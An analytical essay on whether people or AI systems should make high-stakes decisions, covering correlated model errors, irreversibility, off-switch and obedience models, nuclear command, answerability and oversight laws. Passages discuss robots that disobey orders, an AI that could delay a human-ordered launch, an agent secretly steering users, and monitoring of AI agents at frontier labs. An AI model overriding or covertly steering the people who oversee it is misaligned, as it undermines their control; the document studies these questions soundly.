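If the harm simply adds up, the two networks are equally bad. But working hospitals can take patients from 50 failed ones, which is impossible when all 1,000 fail. Suppose people ran the sites instead, with independent errors at a rate of 10%. They would cause about 100 failures, twice the AI's average. If a single failure costs 1 and a failure of the whole network costs *S*, the shared AI system has an expected cost of 0.05*S*. People are the better choice once *S* exceeds 2,000, when losing the whole network is more than twice as bad as 1,000 separate failures.

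When one system decides many cases, the worst possible loss is larger than it would be if the cases were split among many separate deciders. This is an exception to the argument that fear of disaster is a reason to let the more accurate party decide, because that argument covered only single cases.

The hospitals may not correct the problem on their own. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker even though its correlated failures leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. A hospital that switches to a less accurate system bears all the consequences of its extra errors, but most of the benefit goes to others.

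Buying models from different suppliers may be a weaker remedy than it seems, because the models can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

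In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of that 20% were presumably weak applicants whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole difference.

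Extra copies of one model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

Whether this favours people depends on how often they make the same mistakes as each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that nobody can say models agree "too much" without first choosing a standard for how much agreement to expect. Kim and colleagues used random guessing as their standard, but people also fall for the same tempting wrong answers. Radiologists learn from similar textbooks and follow similar guidelines, so assuming that 1,000 of them would fail independently is too generous.

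### Losses that nobody can undo

Irreversibility is a reason for caution even when everyone agrees on the error rates. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on work by Dixit and Pindyck, who in 1994 likened an irreversible decision that can be postponed to a financial option. Acting now uses up the option, while waiting preserves the chance to decide with better information.

Suppose an operation does 10 units of good if the diagnosis is right, which is 70% likely, and 20 units of harm if it is wrong. Operating now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit on average. If a month's delay does 1 unit of harm but allows time for a test that settles the diagnosis, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 units on average. Operating now is better than never operating, but much worse than waiting.

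*Metis AI* concludes that AI systems built to maximise expected utility are ill suited to such decisions. This goes too far, since the 6 units in the example are themselves an expected utility. A system would go wrong if its designers left out the value of waiting, but a surgeon can overlook it too. The argument supports delay whether a human or an AI decides. If the surgeon misdiagnoses more patients than the AI, the permanence of the operation doesn't make the surgeon a better judge.

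Users seem to care about irreversibility. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, the task presented as having the highest stakes received ratings similar to those of the low-stakes tasks. But when the agent did something irreversible that other people could see, students lost trust in it and wanted it to ask for confirmation. The tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study can't establish which feature caused this reaction.

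Irreversibility bears more directly on who should decide because it limits how much people can learn from the AI's mistakes. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines stakes in these terms in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may do badly on a new kind of case, but retraining corrects the problem before the losses become serious.

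In the formal version, *ρ* is the most that a single decision can cost, *k* is how many decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and *T* is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, within a constant multiple of

*ρk*√*T*.

The average loss per decision then shrinks as *T* grows. With a constant of 1, a maximum loss of €100 per decision, and retraining that takes effect after ten decisions, the limit on the average loss is €10 per decision over 10,000 decisions and €1 over a million. If one decision could lose €1 billion, the limit on the total loss over 10,000 decisions would be €1 trillion, which is too high to offer any protection. Mathematicians can prove such limits for simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks, the kind of system behind modern AI, but does not prove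 it. The argument also requires that people can judge the decisions well enough to train on them, and that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources.

On this definition, slow feedback raises the stakes just as a larger loss does. A missed cancer may not be discovered for a year, and by then the flawed system may have read another 50,000 scans. A hospital could lower the stakes by having radiologists re-read a sample of scans every week, without giving them the final say on the rest.

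Christiano also warns that a series of low-stakes decisions can end very badly. If people don't understand what AI systems are doing, things may get worse in thousands of small steps. A rule that reserves only the gravest decisions for people would not prevent this, because none of those steps would look grave.

### Accurate systems with different goals

An AI system could predict perfectly which patients will relapse and still choose the wrong treatment, if its developer had trained it to reduce costs and the hospital cared more about survival. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a person should delegate to an agent that may have different goals. In this account, the answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it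 can access.

They begin with an agent that shares the person's values and faces the same problems. When should the person be willing to delegate every possible decision to it? A theorem by Dorst and colleagues gives the answer: exactly when the person totally trusts the agent. Total trust means that on learning the agent expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, the person also expects it to be at least *t*:

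E[*X* | the agent's expectation of *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every *X* and every *t*.

This requirement is hard to meet because it covers every quantity. If the person thinks the agent is too optimistic about even one kind of tumour, the person would expect to do better alone on at least one possible decision.

The requirement is stricter when the person and the agent may have different values. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that the person should then be willing to delegate every decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would make the person rank actions as the agent does. If they would still rank two actions differently, a decision could arise between just those two, and the agent would choose the one the person considers worse. An excellent record on mammograms is therefore very weak support for giving a system authority over everything a hospital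 does.

Delegating a narrower range of decisions requires much less. In one of their examples, a person who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a bet that pays 1 − *x* if it rains and loses *x* if it doesn't. The agent is accurate but underconfident, putting the chance of rain at 60% whenever rain is coming and at 40% whenever it isn't. If *x* is 0.5, the agent accepts the bet on wet days and rejects it on dry days, for an average gain of 0.25, while the person alone has an expected gain of zero. For other values of *x*, the agent does at least as well as the person would alone. The person may still disagree with the agent's choice. If *x* is 0.9 and the agent announces 60%, the person can infer that rain is certain and would want the bet, but the agent turns it down. Delegating this kind of bet is still rational, because without the agent the person would have turned it down too.

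A difference in values can also outweigh the benefit of better information. Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and she gets 2 on average if she always opens it. Bob learns one value that is not in the box. If he shared her values, letting him decide would raise her average by 0.33, to 2.33. But Bob is equally likely to value opening the box 4 more or 3 less than she does, which lowers her average from delegating by 0.42, to 1.92. Since this is less than the 2 she gets by deciding herself, Alice should keep the decision.

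Greater reach can also favor delegation. In another example, Alice has access to three kinds of box, which earn her 0.67 on average, while Bob also has access to two better kinds and averages 1.90. Alice would gain by delegating to him even if he kept 1 unit each time. But greater reach can also make things worse, because an agent with more options may have access to more harmful ones. Alice could try delegating for a while, but Herrmann and colleagues note that trial and error becomes less workable as the stakes rise.

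### When a machine should let people stop it

A machine that is unsure what people want may serve them better by letting them intervene. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that can take an action worth *U* to a person, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the person allow or stop it. If π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, the value of deferring to the person is

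Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

Δ is the expected result of waiting for the person to decide, minus the expected result of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better. If the person always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, because the person allows the good actions and stops the bad ones.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the action does 10 units of good and a 10% chance that it does 50 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Deferring to an infallible person is worth 9, so Δ is 5. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 9 − 14*e*, which is better than acting at once if *e* is below about 36%. So even a fairly confident robot can do better by deferring to a rather unreliable person.

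Making both the benefit and the harm ten times larger would leave the limit at 36%. If only the harm grows, from 50 to 500, acting at once has a negative expected value, so the robot's best choice on its own is to switch off. Deferring is then worth 9 − 59*e*, which is better than switching off only if *e* is below about 15%. In this example, the greater danger requires a more reliable person, because an unreliable one might approve an action that the robot alone would not have taken.

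Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently. They set π(*U*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. Under this formula people seldom make serious mistakes, since the chance of a wrong choice falls as more depends on it. Raising the stakes therefore does make deferring more attractive, but only because the formula assumes that people choose better when it matters more. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the value of deferring becomes

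Δ = *σ*² E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*),

where π′(*U*) measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's value, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's own best guess. Deferring is worth more when the robot is less certain and the person is more responsive. Their example of when not to defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

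Later work supports the link between uncertainty and deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when people are fallible, a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty is too inefficient to be useful.

In these models, only the person knows what the action is worth. This assumption fits decisions that depend on what a patient wants, such as whether to accept a disfiguring operation for a slightly better chance of survival. It fits reading a scan less well, because the radiologist has no privileged knowledge of whether a shadow is cancer.

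In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that infers what a person wants from a series of orders. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never gives a bad one. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, and the worse the person's orders are, the more it eventually gains from disobedience.

This result assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people care about. In simulations, robots whose models left out some of those things disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant extras erred towards obedience and still did well in the long run. Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often its own inferences would have led it to obey a first order. If it would often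 have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. They advise erring on the side of obedience for now, a reason for human authority that weakens as the models improve.

### Nuclear weapons

Most of these reasons apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no record from which to estimate how often an AI system would be wrong about a launch, a strike cannot be undone, and no later feedback could make up for the mistake. On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the US national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement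 before.

The statement does not specify what human control requires. A president with minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack can decide what to do, but the quality of that decision may depend almost entirely on the warning. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the political principle into working safeguards.

A more recent understanding covers more decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. This may demand less than the earlier understanding, because a person who routinely approves whatever the system recommends is involved but exercises little control.

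Human control of a launch can be justified even if the person is no more accurate than the AI. If an AI system would wrongly recommend a launch in 5% of crises, and a person would independently approve 10% of those recommendations, requiring both to agree reduces the chance of a wrongful launch to 0.5%. It also increases the risk of launching late, or not at all, when a launch is warranted. This reasoning supports a human veto over one irreversible act, but not letting a person launch against the AI's advice. It also implies that an AI system that detects a false alarm should be able to delay a launch that a person has ordered.

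### Uncertainty about people

The main reply to the precautionary argument is that human performance in grave cases is uncertain too. The radiologists' 10% also came from tests made up mostly of ordinary cases. A tumour that was rare in the AI's training data is probably also rare in most radiologists' experience. People in an emergency may be tired, frightened or short of time. Their goals can also differ from the patient's, for example when a doctor chooses a treatment partly to avoid a lawsuit.

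High stakes do not make people careful enough to eliminate even simple mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite studies of hospital drug charts, where errors can be fatal. Errors affected between 1.2% and 31% of administrations, with a median of about 5%, and wrong doses alone affected roughly 1% to 2%. Ord and colleagues used these figures to estimate how often experts miscalculate risks, but the figures are just as relevant to how often professionals make mistakes when lives are at stake.

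The earlier calculation can include this doubt. Let *r* be the probability that the radiologists' true error rate on grave cases is also 50%, and otherwise 10%. The radiologists are then the better choice only if

0.05 + 0.45*p* > 0.10 + 0.40*r*.

If *r* is zero, *p* has to exceed 11%, as before. It has to exceed 20% if *r* is 10%, and 33% if *r* is 25%. A hospital that allows for a hidden weakness in the AI but takes the radiologists' test results at face value will therefore leave too many decisions to the radiologists.

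We may know more about the human's reliability than the AI's. A hospital may have audited a radiologist's readings for twenty years, including some unusual cases, while its AI system arrived last spring and changes with every update. Caution is then a reason to give the radiologist the final say, at least until the AI has a comparable record. This argument doesn't apply to a doctor whose high-stakes decisions nobody has ever checked.

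## The case for an answerable human

A long enough record could settle most doubts about an AI system's reliability, but one objection to letting it decide would remain. The objection is that someone whom the state jails, or whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment, is entitled to have a person answer for the decision, however reliable the system is. Six US medical bodies relied partly on this idea when they stressed that doctors take responsibility for the care they provide.

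The argument has three premises:

1. A serious decision about a person is acceptable only if somebody can answer for it.
2. An AI system cannot answer for anything.
3. Only a human with the final say can answer for the decision instead.

If all three are true, a person should make serious decisions even when the AI makes fewer mistakes.

Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, reversing it, taking the blame or paying compensation. These tasks often fall to different parties. After a botched operation, the surgeon may explain what happened while the hospital pays and a regulator decides whether the surgeon keeps a licence.

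Keeping a less accurate person in charge leads to more mistakes. If a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year, and an AI system would get 5% wrong while officials get 8% wrong, leaving the decisions to officials means 300 more wrong decisions a year. Defenders of the argument have to hold that answerability is worth those extra errors.

The price can be compared with the benefit. As before, let *L* be the loss from a wrong decision, and *a* and *h* the error rates of the AI and the human. If having an answerable person decide is worth a fraction *v* of that loss, the human should keep the final say when

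*vL* > *L*(*h* − *a*), or simply *v* > *h* − *a*.

In the benefits office, officials should decide only if their answerability is worth more than 3% of the harm a wrong decision does, and that threshold is the same whether the claim is for €50 or for someone's only income. High stakes therefore favour the human only if the value of answerability grows faster than the harm. A defender could say that it does, perhaps because a state needs a special kind of justification to imprison people but not to fine them for parking.

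### Knowing better and having the right to decide

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better does not entitle anyone to rule. He grants that some people may know better than others which political decisions are better, but he denies that they should therefore rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. Raz's thesis, by contrast, does allow better guidance to justify authority.

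If Estlund is right, an AI system's lower error rate doesn't entitle it to decide whom the state jails, but accuracy doesn't entitle a judge to do so either. Judges get their authority from a constitution or statute, and a legislature could give some of it to a formula in the same way. Legislatures already do something like this with mechanical rules, such as the income threshold for a tax credit. Estlund's point therefore shows that someone with the right to do so must authorise the decision-maker, not that the decision-maker must be human.

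This argument also applies to fewer decisions than the phrase "high stakes" suggests. It applies to sentencing, because the defendant cannot refuse the sentence and reasonable people disagree about what a just one is. It doesn't apply to a radiologist reading a scan, because the patient can still refuse the biopsy and reasonable people agree on what makes a reading correct, since a laboratory can check it.

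Some lawyers go further than Estlund and claim that people have a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered four possible grounds for this right: that humans are more accurate than machines, that those affected have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual, and that machine decisions harm third parties. Huq found that none of these justifies a general right. In most cases, Huq would instead have courts enforce a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, roughly one whose risk estimates match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

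Much of Huq's case rests on comparing machines with real officials. An official who spends two minutes on a file and sends a form letter gives the applicant neither a hearing nor useful reasons. An automated procedure could invite the applicant to correct the facts and then recalculate the result. If the goal is to give applicants a hearing and reasons, the law can require both directly, whether an official or a machine decides.

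One defence of the right is harder to answer in this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy the people who judge should also be open to judgement. A juror who convicts could one day be a defendant, and knows what it would mean to lose years to prison. Greater accuracy would not put an AI system in that position. The argument is plausible for criminal trials, where a community condemns one of its members. It has little bearing on reading mammograms, setting credit limits or choosing which building to inspect first, so it supports leaving a certain kind of judgement to humans, not high-stakes decisions in general.

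### Who answers when an AI system errs

Few people dispute that today's AI systems cannot fully answer for what they do. A language model can produce an explanation, and it can reverse a decision if its operator allows it, but it has no money to pay compensation and punishing it would serve no obvious purpose. People disagree about whether this leaves nobody to answer for its actions.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can create a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the decision. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could control it and foresee what it would do. The programmer of an ordinary machine wrote its rules, and so is responsible if a rule is harmful. A learning system develops its own rules from data and may keep changing them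 after it is sold, so neither the programmer nor the operator can predict its behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it.

Critics reply that people still chose to sell and use the machine. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on the arrangements people adopt, not on the technology alone. A company may be unable to predict what its system will do, but it knows this when it sells the system. The hospital that buys it chooses which patients to use it on and how often to test it. Both can answer for those choices even if neither could have foreseen a particular mistake, much as the owner of a dangerous animal can answer for a bite.

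This reply deals with compensation better than with blame. A patient may die even though the developer and the hospital both took every reasonable precaution. The hospital can pay the family, but nobody has done anything wrong. John Danaher, another philosopher, calls this a retribution gap, because people want to punish somebody and nobody is a suitable target.

Human decisions leave the same gap, however. A careful radiologist who misses an ambiguous shadow hasn't been negligent, so the patient's family has nobody to blame then either. Putting a person in charge closes the gap only when that person is at fault. If the AI makes half as many mistakes, insisting on the radiologist means accepting more harm to patients so that somebody deserves blame for some of it.

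### The nearest person takes the blame

Under the third premise, a person can fairly answer for a decision only if they were able to change it. That takes time, information and enough skill to notice that something is wrong, so having a human somewhere in the process is not enough.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. Operators relied on the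 light and misread the emergency, and early accounts blamed human error.

A later case is less clear-cut. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had given her alone the dull task of watching a car that almost never needed help, and people are bad at such tasks.

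Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, found the same weakness in government rules. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". Green concluded from the available experiments and field studies that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials can present the human overseer as a safeguard and then blame that person if the algorithm fails.

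Green's review undermines the third premise, which assumes that whoever has the final say is in a position to answer for the result. It does not show that overseers never help. How often they do varies by field and has to be measured. People without the final say can also answer for a result. A minister can resign over decisions made by junior staff, and a hospital director can explain why the hospital bought an AI system and what its tests found.

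In 2015, Australia's government began using automated income averaging to claim back welfare payments, under a scheme known as "Robodebt", and removed much of the checking that staff had done. The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. No official had judged most of those cases individually, but a royal commission in 2023 traced the scheme to the choices of particular ministers and civil servants, and the government repaid the money. This took years, during which many people paid debts they did not owe. Claimants would have been much better off if they could have reached someone with the power to cancel the debt.

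### What current laws require

Legislators have mostly assigned authority by stakes. They require some human role in decisions that can do serious harm, without asking whether the human or the machine is more accurate. The required role varies widely.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing. Under the human oversight rules in the European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having information that should lead them to reject it.

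None of this requires a person to decide a case. An employer could let a high-risk system rank every applicant, assign a trained person to oversee it, and comply with Article 14 even if that person never changed a ranking. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate.

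The organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. *Automation bias in the AI Act* nevertheless argues that the Act places too much of the burden on providers, since over-reliance also comes from the setting in which people work. A provider that warns about automation bias in the manual still cannot control how many cases an employer gives each reviewer per hour.

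These rules do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were late.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions made by a computer without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, *CHAPTER III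 Rights of the data subject* guarantees at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

Article 22 is therefore closer to a right to a human decision than anything in the AI Act, but it has a loophole. If a bank clerk approves every score with a click, the bank can say that a human decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023 by holding that a credit agency's score can count as the automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

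The European Commission has since proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. The campaign group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) that member states appeared to have dropped that change from their draft. Member states agreed a common position on the package in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

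Some US states require a human to make certain decisions. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, a health insurer may not let an AI system deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that determination. Insurers may still automate approvals, so the law protects patients from the error they fear most, being wrongly refused care, but not from approvals of useless treatment.

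An August 2025 Illinois law bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting psychotherapy with clients, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI drafts. Therapists may still use AI for tasks like scheduling and notes. The ban on independent decisions would apply even to a system that had outperformed therapists in trials.

A duty to decide can also become a formality. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 computer-flagged claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. If the report is right, a licensed doctor was answerable for every refusal, but this did almost nothing for patients.

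### How blame changes decisions

The argument for an answerable human assumes that answering for decisions improves them or at least does no harm. But people who expect blame try to avoid it, and the decision that attracts the least blame may not be the best one.

In bail decisions, only one kind of mistake is visible. Everyone can see the error when a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails one who would have stayed out of trouble. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man in Kentucky who spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not pay $7,500 bail. Nobody can know whether he would have come to court without it, so the judge could hardly be held accountable for the decision.

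Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, turned this into a model. Let *P*ₘ be the chance that a defendant released without money bail will commit a crime or miss court, and *C*ₘ the blame the judge would then face. Let *P*ᵈ be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *C*ᵈ what that costs the judge. The judge demands money when

*P*ₘ × *C*ₘ > *P*ᵈ × *C*ᵈ.

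If a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct after release, and the judge's blame for it would be 10, release has an expected loss to the judge of 2. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3, its expected loss is 1.5, so the judge sets money bail. An official recommendation to release the defendant gives the judge something to point to if things go wrong. If it cuts the blame from 10 to 7 while the chance of misconduct stays at 20%, the expected loss from release falls to 1.4, and the judge releases the defendant.

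Kentucky ran something close to this experiment. Its court staff already used a checklist to score defendants from 0 to 24 and could tell judges whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law kept the scoring the same but recommended release without money bail for everyone scoring below 14. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a short reason over the phone, such as "flight risk". If judges had used the tool only for information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

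Albright compared how decisions changed on either side of the cutoff in about 131,000 cases. Lenient decisions rose by as much as 50% in the cases that the recommendation covered. Part of that rise may have come from the law also requiring judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously done in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cutoff. Both increases are relative to the earlier rate. Among people on minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a checklist, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

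Albright says the results are consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame. The results don't prove this, because the court data don't record judges' motives. Some judges may have seen the recommendation as an instruction from the legislature, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Kentucky's checklist was also much simpler than modern AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The two findings are compatible if a prediction alone gives judges little protection from blame but a recommendation backed by the legislature gives them a lot.

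An official who ignores a recommendation can also be blamed more if the decision turns out badly. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment. A judge who could face similar blame still has the final say but has a strong personal reason to follow the tool's recommendation.

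Doctors face a similar pressure from juries. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a story in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, a doctor either followed or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Legal doctrine may well support the insurer Richard Anderson's warning about following unusual advice, but these mock jurors did not judge doctors who followed it as harshly as the warning implies.

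In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked about 1,300 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had found the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. The radiologist had made the same mistake whether or not the AI had found the problem. Participants tended to be more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, which suggests that jurors otherwise assume the AI is usually right when it flags something.

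A radiologist who knows this has a reason to order a test whenever the AI raises even a weak flag. That may be good for patients when a missed cancer is much worse than a needless test, as in the earlier example where dismissing a flag required 95% confidence. But the legal pressure would exist even if the AI flagged half of all healthy women. These experiments measured reactions to short written stories, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation, so the percentages may not carry over to trials.

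### Overseeing a more expert decision-maker

Governments have long had to control bodies that know more than they do. Legislatures give power to expert agencies that regulate medicines or pollution, and courts review their decisions. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from US administrative law for using AI to govern AI, and several apply to other decisions.

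The first is that delegation should have limits. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and on major questions it must grant the power explicitly. Caputo suggests that people might similarly keep control of matters such as the military use of autonomous AI. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of the laws that define their powers. This is close to Estlund's distinction, since an agency may know far more than a court about air pollution without having the right to decide how far its own authority extends.

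Courts also check how an agency reached its decision. Under "hard look" review, a judge who could not design an emissions limit can still ask whether the agency considered the evidence and responded to objections. The agency has to defend its decision with the reasons it relied on at the time, not with better ones its lawyers thought of later. A court that finds a serious flaw will usually send the matter back to the agency instead of setting the limit itself. This keeps the agency's expertise in use while giving a less expert court real power over the agency.

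An AI system's reasons are harder to check. A language model can write a plausible justification that has little connection to what produced its answer, and a court cannot question it under oath. But Caputo suggests that techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings could eventually reveal more about its reasons than we can learn about an official's. Until they do, the analogy works best when the hospital or agency using the system has to justify relying on it.

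Caputo would let AI propose the thresholds at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation, while an accountable human accepts or rejects them. As with all sign-off rules, the weakness is that the human may accept everything. A proposal published in November 2026 would measure how often that happens.

The proposal comes from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research. It concerns the companies that build the most advanced AI, which increasingly use AI agents to do their own research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Humans still make the consequential choices, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions, but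 it has not said which ones.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose three things about authorisation. The first is which decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run or shutting down an AI agent. The second is any case in which an AI agent made such a decision anyway. The third is what share of deliberately flawed proposals human reviewers overrode when the company mixed them in with real ones as a test. Airport security already tests screeners this way, by adding fictitious weapons to their X-ray images.

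The test addresses the right question because it separates a person who can answer for a decision from one who merely signs it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Some of them might have chosen it anyway, but a high approval rate for planted errors would leave no such doubt.

The share of flawed proposals caught is not enough on its own, though, since a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. If 50 of 1,000 proposals are flawed, and a reviewer rejects 40 of those along with 95 sound ones, the catch rate is 80% but override precision is only about 30%. This reviewer does more good than harm only if approving a flawed proposal is at least 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one. That may be true for releasing a dangerous model but not for a routine experiment, so companies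 would need to report both rates for each type of decision. Reviewers who suspect a test may also be more alert than usual, which Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge would make the results look too good.

### Answerability without a human final say

If people can answer for a decision without making it, a hospital or government could let the more accurate party decide and arrange separately for someone to answer for the decision. The simplest way is to give reasons on request. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system have a right to ask the organisation what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The consumer federation BEUC, which campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough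 to let people challenge the result. "Your score was too low" would fail that test, but "We recorded your income as €900 a month" might pass, because the applicant can show that it was €1,900.

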